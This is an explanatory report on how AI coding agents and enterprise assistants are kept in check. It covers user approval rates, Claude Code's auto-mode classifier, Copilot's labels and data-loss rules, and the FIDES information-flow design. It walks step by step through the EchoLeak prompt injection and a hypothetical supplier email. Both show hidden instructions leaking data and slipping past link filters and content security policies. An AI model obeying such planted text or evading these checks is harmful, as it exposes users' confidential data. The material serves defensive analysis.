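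Many users avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose with experience. Anthropic cautions, in text reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that part of the rise may come from users who always wanted more independence and learned how to change the default. People who dislike the product also stop using it, so the experienced users who remain are the more trusting ones.

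Anthropic's strongest evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They did coding work in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers may be more careful with their company's servers than these testers, who had no code of their own at stake. The low stakes are a weaker explanation for the drop within a session, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who didn't.

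Two academic studies looked at ordinary users and milder mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to allow or deny every action, a second saw only the actions a model escalated, and a third began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

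| Group | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setup |

The people who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Yan found the difference from the first group statistically reliable, but not the difference from the second after correcting for multiple comparisons. The study also found no evidence that people read more carefully when software asks them less often. Participants with automatic review saw eight fewer prompts and still approved slightly more of the seven unrequested actions than the group that saw every prompt. The study was a single simulated session of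 about 11 minutes, without ethics review, and some of the actions were mild enough that a sensible person might accept them. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport.

The other study is *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, the University of Washington and two other universities, presented in May 2026. They recruited 205 people and asked each to make data-sharing decisions in 20 imagined situations, such as booking a flight. In five of them, the agent also asked for data it didn't need. The researchers prompted participants to think about privacy beforehand and warned them on each question that the agent might ask for too much.

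Participants' decisions to share data depended a lot on whether they understood the task. When they wrongly believed the task required a piece of data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. When they correctly judged it unnecessary, they refused to share it only 62.5% of the time. They were more careful with obviously sensitive items, and withheld social security numbers in about 46% of the cases where the task required them.

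Wu and colleagues propose a model that learns a user's preferences and answers for them. It predicted users' decisions with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when limited to high-confidence predictions. These figures measure agreement with the user's choices, so a perfect predictor would also repeat the user's mistakes, including most of the sharing of unnecessary data.

The professional developers interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched an agent more or less closely depending on the risk, how much they trusted it, how much time they had, and how tired they were. They also wanted to know whether they could undo an action, information that few confirmation prompts include.

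### Auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode lets a classifier answer most of the prompts. It works in roughly this way, according to Anthropic:

1. A probe scans whatever Claude reads, such as files and web pages. If the text looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning for Claude.
2. Claude proposes an action. Reading and searching files and editing files in the project go ahead without the classifier.
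3. For other actions, including shell commands and web requests, a fast model makes a yes-or-no decision. It errs towards blocking.
4. If it blocks the action, the classifier considers the same information again with more careful reasoning, and can overrule the first decision.
5. If the action stays blocked, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

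The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or anything Claude has read. Claude's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier, and text on a web page can't reach it directly. Chrome's User Alignment Critic is isolated in a similar way. In both products, a planner that reads untrusted text still proposes the actions, so neither is a quarantine design.

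The first published tests showed how the two stages trade caution for convenience.

| Test | Fast model alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unauthorised actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data thefts missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. According to Anthropic, in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it may treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* adds that the classifier may miss risks when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it lacks context about the environment. Anthropic recommends isolated environments even with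 auto mode on, and human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure.

Because the classifier doesn't receive what Claude reads, it can't determine whether Claude looked up or invented a job name that appears in an action but not in the user's messages. The false address in the electricity example would probably pass because the classifier's input doesn't show which message supplied it. Edits inside the project skip the classifier, so auto mode would not examine the weakened login check. Anthropic relies on developers to find such changes through version control.

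In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and in late October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, and attacks from a set that Anthropic never saw also succeeded less often.

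Anthropic's comparison with Codex is weaker evidence of how well the classifier works. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to run 720 injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, Codex's equivalent. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with no safeguards, so the models' own resistance accounted for nearly all of the result. The attacks had also been designed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The GPT-5.6 Sol results are a better measure of what a reviewer adds, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and no review, compared with 5.83% with Auto-review.

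Auto mode has a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside site, that the classifier should never approve. A model decides whether an action belongs in the category and can be wrong, so the control is not deterministic, despite its name. In Google's cloud agent, by contrast, Action Safety Agent can bring back a confirmation prompt after the user has chosen "Always allow".

### One harmful command among a hundred

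Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day, one of them for a harmful command, and approves 97. They might reject the harmful command every time, along with two harmless ones. Or they might click without reading and reject three at random, in which case the harmful command runs on 97% of days. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the developer is catching harmful commands.

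Based on the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, the developer catches the harmful command about 5% of the time if it comes in the second half of the session and, as a generous estimate, 17% of the time if it comes in the first half. Averaging the two gives 11%, so the command runs on at least 89% of days. Removing nine-tenths of the prompts, which leaves ten a day including the harmful one, raises the catch rate only to about 17%, and the command still runs on 83% of days.

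A classifier that catches 89% of harmful commands can be used in two ways:

| Arrangement | Days on which the harmful command runs |
|---|---|
| 100 prompts | At least 89% |
| Ten prompts, including the harmful one | 83% |
| Classifier asks the user about what it flags | 85% |
| Classifier blocks what it flags | 11% |

The third figure adds the 11% that the classifier misses to the 74% that it flags and the user approves anyway. A developer who saw one prompt a day, with a warning, would probably do better than 17%, but the experiment didn't test that. Most of the gain in this example comes from refusing the action without letting the user override the refusal. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, this blocks only about one harmless command every two or three days.

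Claude Code's sandbox cut confirmation prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, and it also limits what a harmful command can reach. If a classifier approves a harmful command by mistake, the command has no such limit unless a sandbox is also on.

### The dispute over Workspace Trust

Coding tools usually also ask developers whether they trust a project's folder when they first open it. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, calls this Workspace Trust. Some vendors treat the answer as a security boundary, so they do not count harm from a project the user has trusted as a flaw in the product.

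In October 2026 Forever Security, a security company, described faults in the browsers built into five coding tools. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a local page in a malicious project could read files outside that project after the developer clicked a link. Anthropic and Microsoft had declined the reports because the user would already have trusted the folder, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*. But Anthropic accepted a similar report that Noma Security filed a day later, so its position is unclear. Gal Weizman of Forever said that everyone clicks "Trust" because a coding tool is unusable without it.

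Cursor had made a similar argument that summer. Manifold Security found that a downloaded project could run a command outside the sandbox, before Cursor asked whether the user trusted the project. Cursor fixed the early execution within three days but closed the report as having no security impact. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Cursor did so because the user had to open an attacker's project and Manifold had not shown a way around workspace trust. Manifold replied that the product is meant for opening other people's projects.

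The vendors have a point, because a project's code gets the developer's permissions as soon as the developer builds or tests it without a sandbox, so a hostile project can do harm even if the coding tool has no flaws. But developers traditionally look at unfamiliar code before they run it, and with these tools, a developer who wants the agent's help inspecting a project has to trust the project first. Weizman offers only an impression, but it fits the approval rates for command prompts.

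A user may also be right to trust a folder when asked, but an attacker can add a file to it later. Forever found that Codex trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there, and websites can save files to that folder without approval, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026).

The wording of the trust prompt probably matters too. Adversa AI, another security company, compared how four command-line agents ask users to trust a project folder, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026). All four offered "yes" as the default. Gemini CLI listed the helper programs that a project would start, while Copilot's prompt did not mention them. An earlier version of Claude Code's prompt warned that the project could run code and let the user trust the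 folder with those helpers turned off, an option Anthropic later removed.

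## Enterprise assistants: inherited permissions, sensitivity labels and data-loss prevention

An enterprise assistant relies on thousands of access decisions that employees made years earlier with only human colleagues in mind, whereas a developer who trusts a project folder makes one decision. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from a company's email, chats and documents, has the most detailed public documentation of its controls. Most of these controls are off until an administrator turns them on. They limit which confidential information Copilot may read, but not whose text may influence it.

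### How Copilot finds material

According to Microsoft, a question to Copilot goes through these steps:

1. The employee types a request in an app such as Word or Teams.
2. Copilot looks for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the service that gives programs access to a company's Microsoft 365 data. It can retrieve only emails, chats and documents that this employee may open.
3. Copilot adds what it finds to the request and sends both to a language model.
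4. The model's answer goes back to the app.

The permission check is deterministic, so a hidden instruction in an email cannot make Copilot retrieve a file that the employee has no right to open, however it is worded. But every request runs with all of the employee's reading rights, even when it involves a stranger's email. Under the stricter rule that David C reported, the assistant's privileges would drop to the stranger's as soon as it read the email.

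### Files that too many people can open

Checking a user's permissions doesn't protect files that were shared too widely. Microsoft has observed that some employees prefer to share files with large groups instead of individuals, and that Copilot uses everything a user can access, including broadly shared files the user doesn't know about. One common cause of oversharing is the built-in group "Everyone except external users". Microsoft explains that adding it to a site or file makes the content visible to the whole organisation.

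Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* gives the example of Alex, a marketing specialist at a fictional company. The company has a budgeting site on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents. Few people know about the site, so its owner never set proper permissions. When Alex asks Copilot about budgets, Copilot answers from the site. There was no attack, and the software worked as designed. The owner's mistake did little harm when Alex would have had to find the site himself.

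Microsoft offers two ways to hide such sites from Copilot. Restricted SharePoint Search limits company-wide search and Copilot to a list of up to 100 approved sites, plus material the user already works with, such as their own files and those colleagues have shared directly with them. It is off by default, and the list starts empty. Restricted Content Discovery instead hides individual sites that an administrator considers risky. It is also off by default, according to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*. It doesn't change permissions, so Alex could still open the budgeting site if someone sent him the address.

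Restricted Content Discovery and Restricted SharePoint Search both make Copilot less useful. Microsoft warns that overusing Restricted Content Discovery leads to inaccurate or incomplete answers, because Copilot has less content to use. Restricted SharePoint Search also worsens search for employees who don't use Copilot. Microsoft presents it as a way to give a company time to check its permissions.

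Microsoft made Restricted Content Discovery stricter in 2026. Copilot could originally use a file on a hidden site if the user had recently opened, edited or shared it. In July Microsoft (2026) announced that it would remove this exception and the Copilot buttons on hidden sites by the end of the month.

Correcting the permissions takes more work. For compliance reasons, administrators cannot see individual files, so they ask site owners to do it, as Microsoft's *Initiate site access reviews for Data access governance reports* describes. The owner receives an email with a link to a report on who can open what, and removes groups or sharing links that shouldn't be there. The review stays pending until the owner marks it as complete. Administrators can now customise the email, partly so that owners don't find it suspicious. If an owner doesn't respond, Microsoft says an administrator can use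 Restricted Access Control to limit the whole site to a specific set of people, regardless of its existing permissions.

### Sensitivity labels and the right to copy

A sensitivity label is a classification, such as "Confidential", that a company defines and attaches to files and emails. Some labels only mark the content, while others also encrypt it and set out what each authorised person may do with it. For Copilot, the important usage right is EXTRACT, which lets a person copy text out of a file. According to Microsoft, Copilot can summarise an encrypted file if the user has both the VIEW and EXTRACT rights, but can only give the user a link to it if they have VIEW alone.

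When an administrator sets up an encrypting label in Purview, Microsoft's data security and compliance service, the preselected permission level is Editor, which includes EXTRACT. Copilot can therefore read a file labelled "Highly Confidential" for anyone with that level of access, unless the administrator chooses a different level or adds another control. Microsoft notes that whoever encrypts a file always keeps the right to extract from it. Outlook's "Do Not Forward" option withholds EXTRACT from recipients, while its "Encrypt-Only" option grants it.

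Withholding EXTRACT restricts Copilot but also stops colleagues from copying text from the file. A company can go further with Double Key Encryption, in which it holds one of the two keys, so neither Copilot nor Microsoft can read the content.

Labels also have gaps. A label on a Teams channel or SharePoint site doesn't apply to the messages and pages inside it, so Copilot may summarise messages from a "Confidential" team without showing any label. Copilot doesn't recognise labels on chats, labels from other organisations, or labels on data it reaches through plugins. In Microsoft Edge, Copilot can use an encrypted document in the active tab even if the user lacks the EXTRACT right, unless the company also uses data-loss prevention there.

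### How labels pass to new documents

A document that Copilot writes from labelled sources inherits their label, or the highest-priority one if the labels differ. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, reports that this has applied to files generated by Copilot since a release on 1 July 2026, although Copilot in Word had done it since early 2024. When he had Copilot turn a conversation about a fictional acquisition into a Word report, the report was labelled "Highly Confidential" even though he hadn't touched the label menu.

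The inherited label replaces a lower-priority label, even one an employee chose by hand, but never a higher-priority one. If Copilot can't apply the label, for example because the destination file is read-only, it doesn't add the text.

This is a limited form of information-flow control. Copilot's inheritance follows the same principle as the scheme that Garby and colleagues describe, in which anything computed from a secret is itself secret. But their scheme also has an "untrusted" label, and Copilot has no equivalent.

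### Blocking labelled content with a rule

Data-loss prevention (DLP) is software that checks content against a company's rules and blocks what the rules forbid. According to Microsoft, companies have been able to write DLP rules that stop Copilot from processing files and emails with chosen labels since November 2024. The file can still appear as a link in Copilot's answer, but Copilot doesn't use its content. The user sees a message that some relevant content was left out because of the organisation's policy. Since autumn 2026, organisations have been able to add a link to their own explanation (Redmond, 2026, *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*).

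A DLP rule is less disruptive than withholding EXTRACT because employees keep their ordinary access to the file and can still copy from it. However, an administrator has to create the rule, and the company needs an expensive licence. A company with Copilot and the cheaper E3 licence can't use this kind of rule without an add-on (Bertram, 2026, *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*). The rule also matches only labels, so it doesn't protect unlabelled files.

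Microsoft also says that the rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails from before 2025, and that DLP can't scan a file that a user uploads directly into a prompt. The rule originally covered only files stored in SharePoint or OneDrive, because Copilot looked up each file's label through its web address. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* describes a change that lets the Office app supply the label, which extends the rule to files on a user's own computer. Microsoft planned to begin the change in mid-April 2026 and revised the timetable in June.

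Another label setting stops Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook from sending content to Microsoft for analysis. It disables Copilot in those apps, but Bertram warns that Copilot Chat and Copilot in Teams can still access the content. The setting also disables suggested replies in Outlook and text predictions, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026).

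| Control | Default | What Copilot loses | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Off | Sites not on the approved list, with exceptions for the user's own material | Complete search results, even for people without Copilot |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Off for every site | The chosen sites | Search results and Copilot buttons for those sites |
| Encryption without EXTRACT | The preselected level grants EXTRACT | The file's content | The ability to copy text |
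| DLP rule on a label | No rule until an administrator creates one | The content of files and emails with that label | Copilot's help with those items |
| Block on content analysis | Off unless an administrator sets it | The content in four Office apps | Text predictions, suggested replies and some warnings |

### When the controls failed

*Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a test of an early version of the DLP rule. Copilot in Word would not summarise a labelled document but apparently still answered questions about it in chat. Microsoft's 2026 documentation describes a stricter block, which disables Copilot's functions in Word, Excel and PowerPoint while such a file is open.

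In a more serious failure, customers reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential despite a DLP rule against it. In an advisory of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot use messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). A fix was reaching customers by 10 February. The rule evidently worked in other folders, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* noted that sent messages presumably contain earlier messages from the same thread, including incoming ones.

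Microsoft told ITPro that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). That is probably true, since users had written the affected messages themselves. But the rule is meant to keep Copilot away from content that the user is allowed to read, so the user's own access is irrelevant. Microsoft also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with an advisory saying that Copilot was processing labelled emails incorrectly.

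After the fix arrived, the reviewer at Microsoft 365 for IT Pros tested the rule with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. The reviewer also remarked that the Sent Items folder seems easy to test before release. The original bug was an ordinary programming error in a deterministic control, and it didn't require an attacker or anyone manipulating the model.

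Outside researchers have also found attacks that made Copilot disclose data. One was EchoLeak, which Microsoft told Fortune (2025) it had fixed before any customer was affected. Another used a flaw that exposed company files and authentication codes, which Okemwa (2026) describes in *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*.

### Other assistants

Like Copilot, Gemini in Google Workspace, Slack's AI search and Glean (a search assistant that covers many of a company's applications) answer from what the signed-in user may open. They therefore share the problem of files that too many people can open. Google's classifiers and link rules for Gemini also address hostile text and the routes by which data can leave, which labels and permissions don't.

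The rule becomes weaker when several people read the same answer. Microsoft's Channel Agent, which answers questions inside a Teams channel, checks the EXTRACT right only for the person asking, so it may summarise a file that other members of the channel can't open. Microsoft warns the person asking, and administrators can turn the agent off. They can't use a DLP rule to keep it away from labelled files, and it ignores information barriers, which companies use to separate departments that must not share information. Any assistant that posts answers in a shared channel, in Slack or elsewhere, raises the same question of whose permissions count.

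### One user, one labelled file and one outside email

Suppose Dana, a finance manager, has permission to open an acquisition plan that a colleague has labelled "Highly Confidential". An attacker who has hijacked a supplier's mail account emails her about an unpaid invoice. The email contains hidden instructions for AI assistants to mention the acquisition price in any reply and to give a new bank account for the payment. Dana asks Copilot to explain the invoice and draft a reply.

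The permission check lets Copilot read both items because Dana can open both. Copilot does not separately check whether the supplier should be able to influence a search of Dana's files. If the model follows the hidden text, it can look up the plan and put the price in the draft.

The label gives some protection. If it encrypts the plan and Dana doesn't have EXTRACT, Copilot can't use the content. If she has EXTRACT, which the default grants, Copilot can use the plan, but the draft should inherit the "Highly Confidential" label, which can limit the damage even after the injection has succeeded. Dana might notice the label and wonder why a reply about an invoice needs it. If the label's encryption admits only employees, the supplier's account may also be unable to open the reply.

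A DLP rule on the label gives firmer protection because it stops Copilot from processing the plan, whatever the email contains. The price stays out of the draft unless it appears somewhere else, such as in a colleague's unlabelled notes or the plan's title, which Copilot may still show as a link.

| Setup | Can the plan's content reach the draft? | Can the email influence the rest of the draft? |
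|---|---|---|
| Label without encryption or a DLP rule | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypting label that grants EXTRACT | Yes, but the draft should inherit the label | Yes |
| Encrypting label without EXTRACT | No | Yes |
| DLP rule on the label | No | Yes |

The false bank account is in the email itself, so none of these controls keeps it out of the draft, and Dana would have to spot it.

An administrator can't fix this with another DLP rule. Microsoft's DLP rules for Copilot can test for a sensitivity label or for a type of sensitive information, such as a credit card number. The test for sensitive information examines only what the user types into the prompt, not the supplier's email. The label test doesn't help either, because the email has no label or has one from another organisation, which Copilot doesn't recognise. No condition tests who wrote the text, so the administrator can't write a rule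 such as "after reading mail from outside, don't use highly confidential files". Such a rule needs labels for trust as well as secrecy, as in Microsoft's research system FIDES.

A company could perhaps approximate such a label by automatically marking all mail from outside and writing a DLP rule that blocks Copilot from reading marked messages. The hidden text would then never reach the model through Dana's mailbox, but Copilot also couldn't explain the supplier's invoice or summarise any message from a customer.

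## EchoLeak and Microsoft's response

An attack much like the supplier's email to Dana worked on the real Copilot in early 2025. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, showed that a stranger could email an employee and make Copilot send the company's internal data to an outside server, an attack they called EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published it, and a year later it released a form of information-flow control for developers.

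### The discovery and the fix

Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot operates, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). They found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which attempted a fix in April and discovered related problems in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, reports that Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers that month. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that this was a very long time for such a repair. One reason was that Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain an unfamiliar kind of flaw to them. Microsoft and Aim went public on 11 June.

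The flaw affects Microsoft 365 Copilot and has the official identifier CVE-2025-32711. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists two scores on the standard ten-point severity scale, 9.3 ("critical") from Microsoft and 7.5 ("high") from the US standards agency NIST. Both scores are based on an attack that requires no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft's is higher because it also counts effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk of altered data.

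Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited, and customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs also knew of no affected customers, according to its report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Outsiders cannot verify that the flaw was not exploited, because Microsoft holds the server logs and victims would probably not have noticed any theft.

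Aim calls EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to click a link, open an attachment or even read the email. Goldman writes that Copilot scans mail in the background, but in Ravia's more detailed account, the email takes effect when the employee asks Copilot a question and it retrieves the message along with other material, so an employee who never used Copilot would presumably have been safe.

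Ravia also introduces the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make a large language model (LLM) use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. For example, a stranger who emails an employee has no right to see the company's files, but the model can read both the email and the files. This is the confused deputy problem in a new setting, and Ravia similarly compares it to a low-privilege program getting a more privileged one to open files for it. He argues that a more specific name than "prompt injection" helps engineers build more specific defences, as the term "stack overflow" did for a common kind of memory error.

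Aim sells protection against scope violations, so it has an interest in presenting them as new. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak on the day of publication as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Aim's specific claim to novelty is that earlier attacks either required the user to point the assistant at a malicious page or severely limited which data could leave, and that EchoLeak did neither.

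### Four defences that let the attack through

Copilot's injection classifiers were meant to keep such emails from reaching the model, but they did not flag this one, which Aim's researchers had worded as instructions to the employee who received it. Ravia considers such a message very hard, though not impossible, to detect. He adds that developers need good collections of real injections to train classifiers, and that these are scarce.

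Copilot's retrieval system then placed the email in the same context as internal documents. The permission check let the email through because it was in the employee's own inbox, even though the sender was a stranger. Aim's researchers also made one email relevant to many different questions, so an attacker would not have had to guess what the employee would ask.

Copilot's permission check still worked. An attacker could obtain only data that the employee was allowed to open and that Copilot had loaded, such as the chat history and retrieved files. Reddy and Gujral overlook this limit when they call EchoLeak a "complete failure" of Copilot's isolation mechanisms.

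The attacker still needed a way to get the data out. Copilot could not send email on its own, but its answers could contain links and images whose addresses carried data. To prevent this, Copilot removed external links from its answers, but the filter recognised the usual way of writing a link and missed another with the same effect. It also missed images written the second way, which are more dangerous because the browser loads them without a click.

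The last defence was a content security policy, a list that tells the browser which addresses a web page may load images and other content from. The attacker's server was not on Copilot's list, so the browser refused to load images from it. But the list included Microsoft services that would fetch content from other addresses on request. One worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but another, part of Microsoft Teams, required no action from the employee. The browser contacted an approved address, and the Microsoft service there passed the data on to the attacker.

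Copilot normally cites the sources of an answer, which might have led the employee to the suspicious email, but the email contained an instruction that prevented this. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

The link filter and the content security policy are deterministic controls, but the filter checked only how a link was written, and the policy checked only the first address that a request went to. An attacker who found these gaps could have used them every time. But Microsoft could close them completely, unlike the gaps in its classifiers.

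Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. That seems right about the theft, but settings could have reduced the data available to steal. A data-loss prevention rule that stopped Copilot from processing files labelled "Highly Confidential" would probably have kept their contents out of the model's context, though unlabelled files would have remained exposed.

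### The layers Microsoft described in July 2025

Microsoft has published little about the fix. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options that restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Gruss told Goldman that agents have an underlying design flaw, because they handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and that the long-term solution is a redesign.

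The month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) described its defences against indirect prompt injection without mentioning EchoLeak. It classified most of them as either deterministic or probabilistic, and the probabilistic ones only make an attack less likely. The table shows how these defences apply to the EchoLeak email.

| Layer | Microsoft's classification | Effect on an attack like EchoLeak |
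|---|---|---|
| Carefully written system prompts | Probabilistic | The model may ignore the email's instructions |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text | Probabilistic | The same |
| Prompt Shields, a classifier | Probabilistic | May catch the email, although similar classifiers missed it |
| Permissions, sensitivity labels and data-loss prevention | Deterministic | Keep chosen files out of Copilot's answers |
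| Blocks on known ways of sending data out | Deterministic | Stop the theft if they cover the route the attacker uses |
| User consent to specific actions | Not classified | None, because EchoLeak needed no action that a user would approve |

User consent is only partly deterministic. Microsoft gives the example of Copilot drafting an email but never sending it by itself. Code can enforce that rule, but the result still depends on whether the user reads the draft.

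Microsoft writes that it does not rely on stopping every injection and designs its systems so that a successful one won't harm customers. This is a sensible aim, but Copilot's design in early 2025 fell short of it. The blocks on outgoing data matter most against theft, but they cover only "known" methods. Microsoft says it blocked one image-based method after Johann Rehberger reported it, and that it looks for variants whenever it fixes a reported flaw. EchoLeak also used images. Microsoft's post does not date Rehberger's report, so it is unclear whether EchoLeak got past that fix or came before it.

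Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact on the user, such as stolen data or an unintended action. An email that only makes Copilot's summary misleading may therefore not qualify, and customers may never see an advisory about it.

The post also lists research projects. TaskTracker checks a model's internal activity for injections, instead of its input and output. In a public contest, more than 800 participants tried to get past prompt injection defences, and Microsoft released over 370,000 of their prompts for other researchers. FIDES is the project closest to a redesign.

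### How FIDES works

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues) presented FIDES in May 2025, the month Microsoft finished repairing EchoLeak. FIDES attaches an integrity label and a confidentiality label to every piece of data. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label can be as simple as "public" or "secret", or it can be the set of people who may read the data.

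As in the scheme that Garby and colleagues describe, a result inherits the labels of everything it came from. With sets of readers, this means that only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. Suppose that Dana and the supplier may read the supplier's email, and that Dana and two colleagues, Priya and Tom, may read the acquisition plan. The readers of a text based on both are

{Dana, supplier} ∩ {Dana, Priya, Tom} = {Dana}.

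The text is also untrusted, because the email is.

The agent's planning model works step by step, roughly as follows:

1. The planner calls a tool, for example to fetch recent emails. Each field of the result, such as a sender or a message body, has its own labels.
2. If a field's labels are more restrictive than those of the conversation so far, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner sees the other fields as usual.
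3. To use a hidden field, the planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a separate model without tools process it. FIDES stores that model's answer in a new variable with the appropriate labels.
4. The planner can also open a variable and read it. The conversation then takes on the variable's labels, which may rule out later actions.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy and blocks calls that violate it.

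Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner can look at trusted results before choosing its next step.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. One allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything that led to it is trusted. Developers can relax this policy for individual values, so that an agent may send a message containing text from the web but may not take the recipient's address from there. The other policy protects secrets by letting the agent send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Dana's agent could not send the supplier text based on the acquisition plan, because only Dana may read the plan.

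FIDES also supports requests that depend on an email's content, which CaMeL handles badly. If the user asks the agent to create a calendar event if an email requests a meeting, the planner can restrict the separate model to answering "yes" or "no". An attacker can falsify that answer but can't fit an instruction into it, so a developer may decide to let the planner act on it. FIDES records each answer's type in the answer's label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer and reject free text from the same email.

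The guarantee covers data that the agent copies or processes directly. FIDES does not prevent an observer from inferring information from which tools the agent calls. Garby and colleagues found the same kind of leak in CaMeL. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent has read a secret.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o. In the table, the "labels only" agent tracks labels and enforces policies but doesn't hide untrusted data from its planner. The percentages are shares of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

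| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels only, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES with policies completed 50% of tasks on average across the four areas, compared with 42% for the labels-only agent and 84% for the unprotected agent. Hiding untrusted data therefore recovers some of the usefulness lost to the policies, and a better model recovers more. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the labels-only agent doubled to 16 percentage points.

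Hiding content in variables is not enough, since 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES when it ran without policies. The planner could still open a variable, read the injection and follow it, because no code checked its next action.

The zeros for FIDES with policies include three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded as successful and that Costa and colleagues reclassified after inspecting them by hand. In some of the cases they reclassified across all the agents, the benchmark had counted an attack as successful although a policy had blocked it. In others, the policies permitted the action, such as a Slack message that contained no link and revealed nothing secret.

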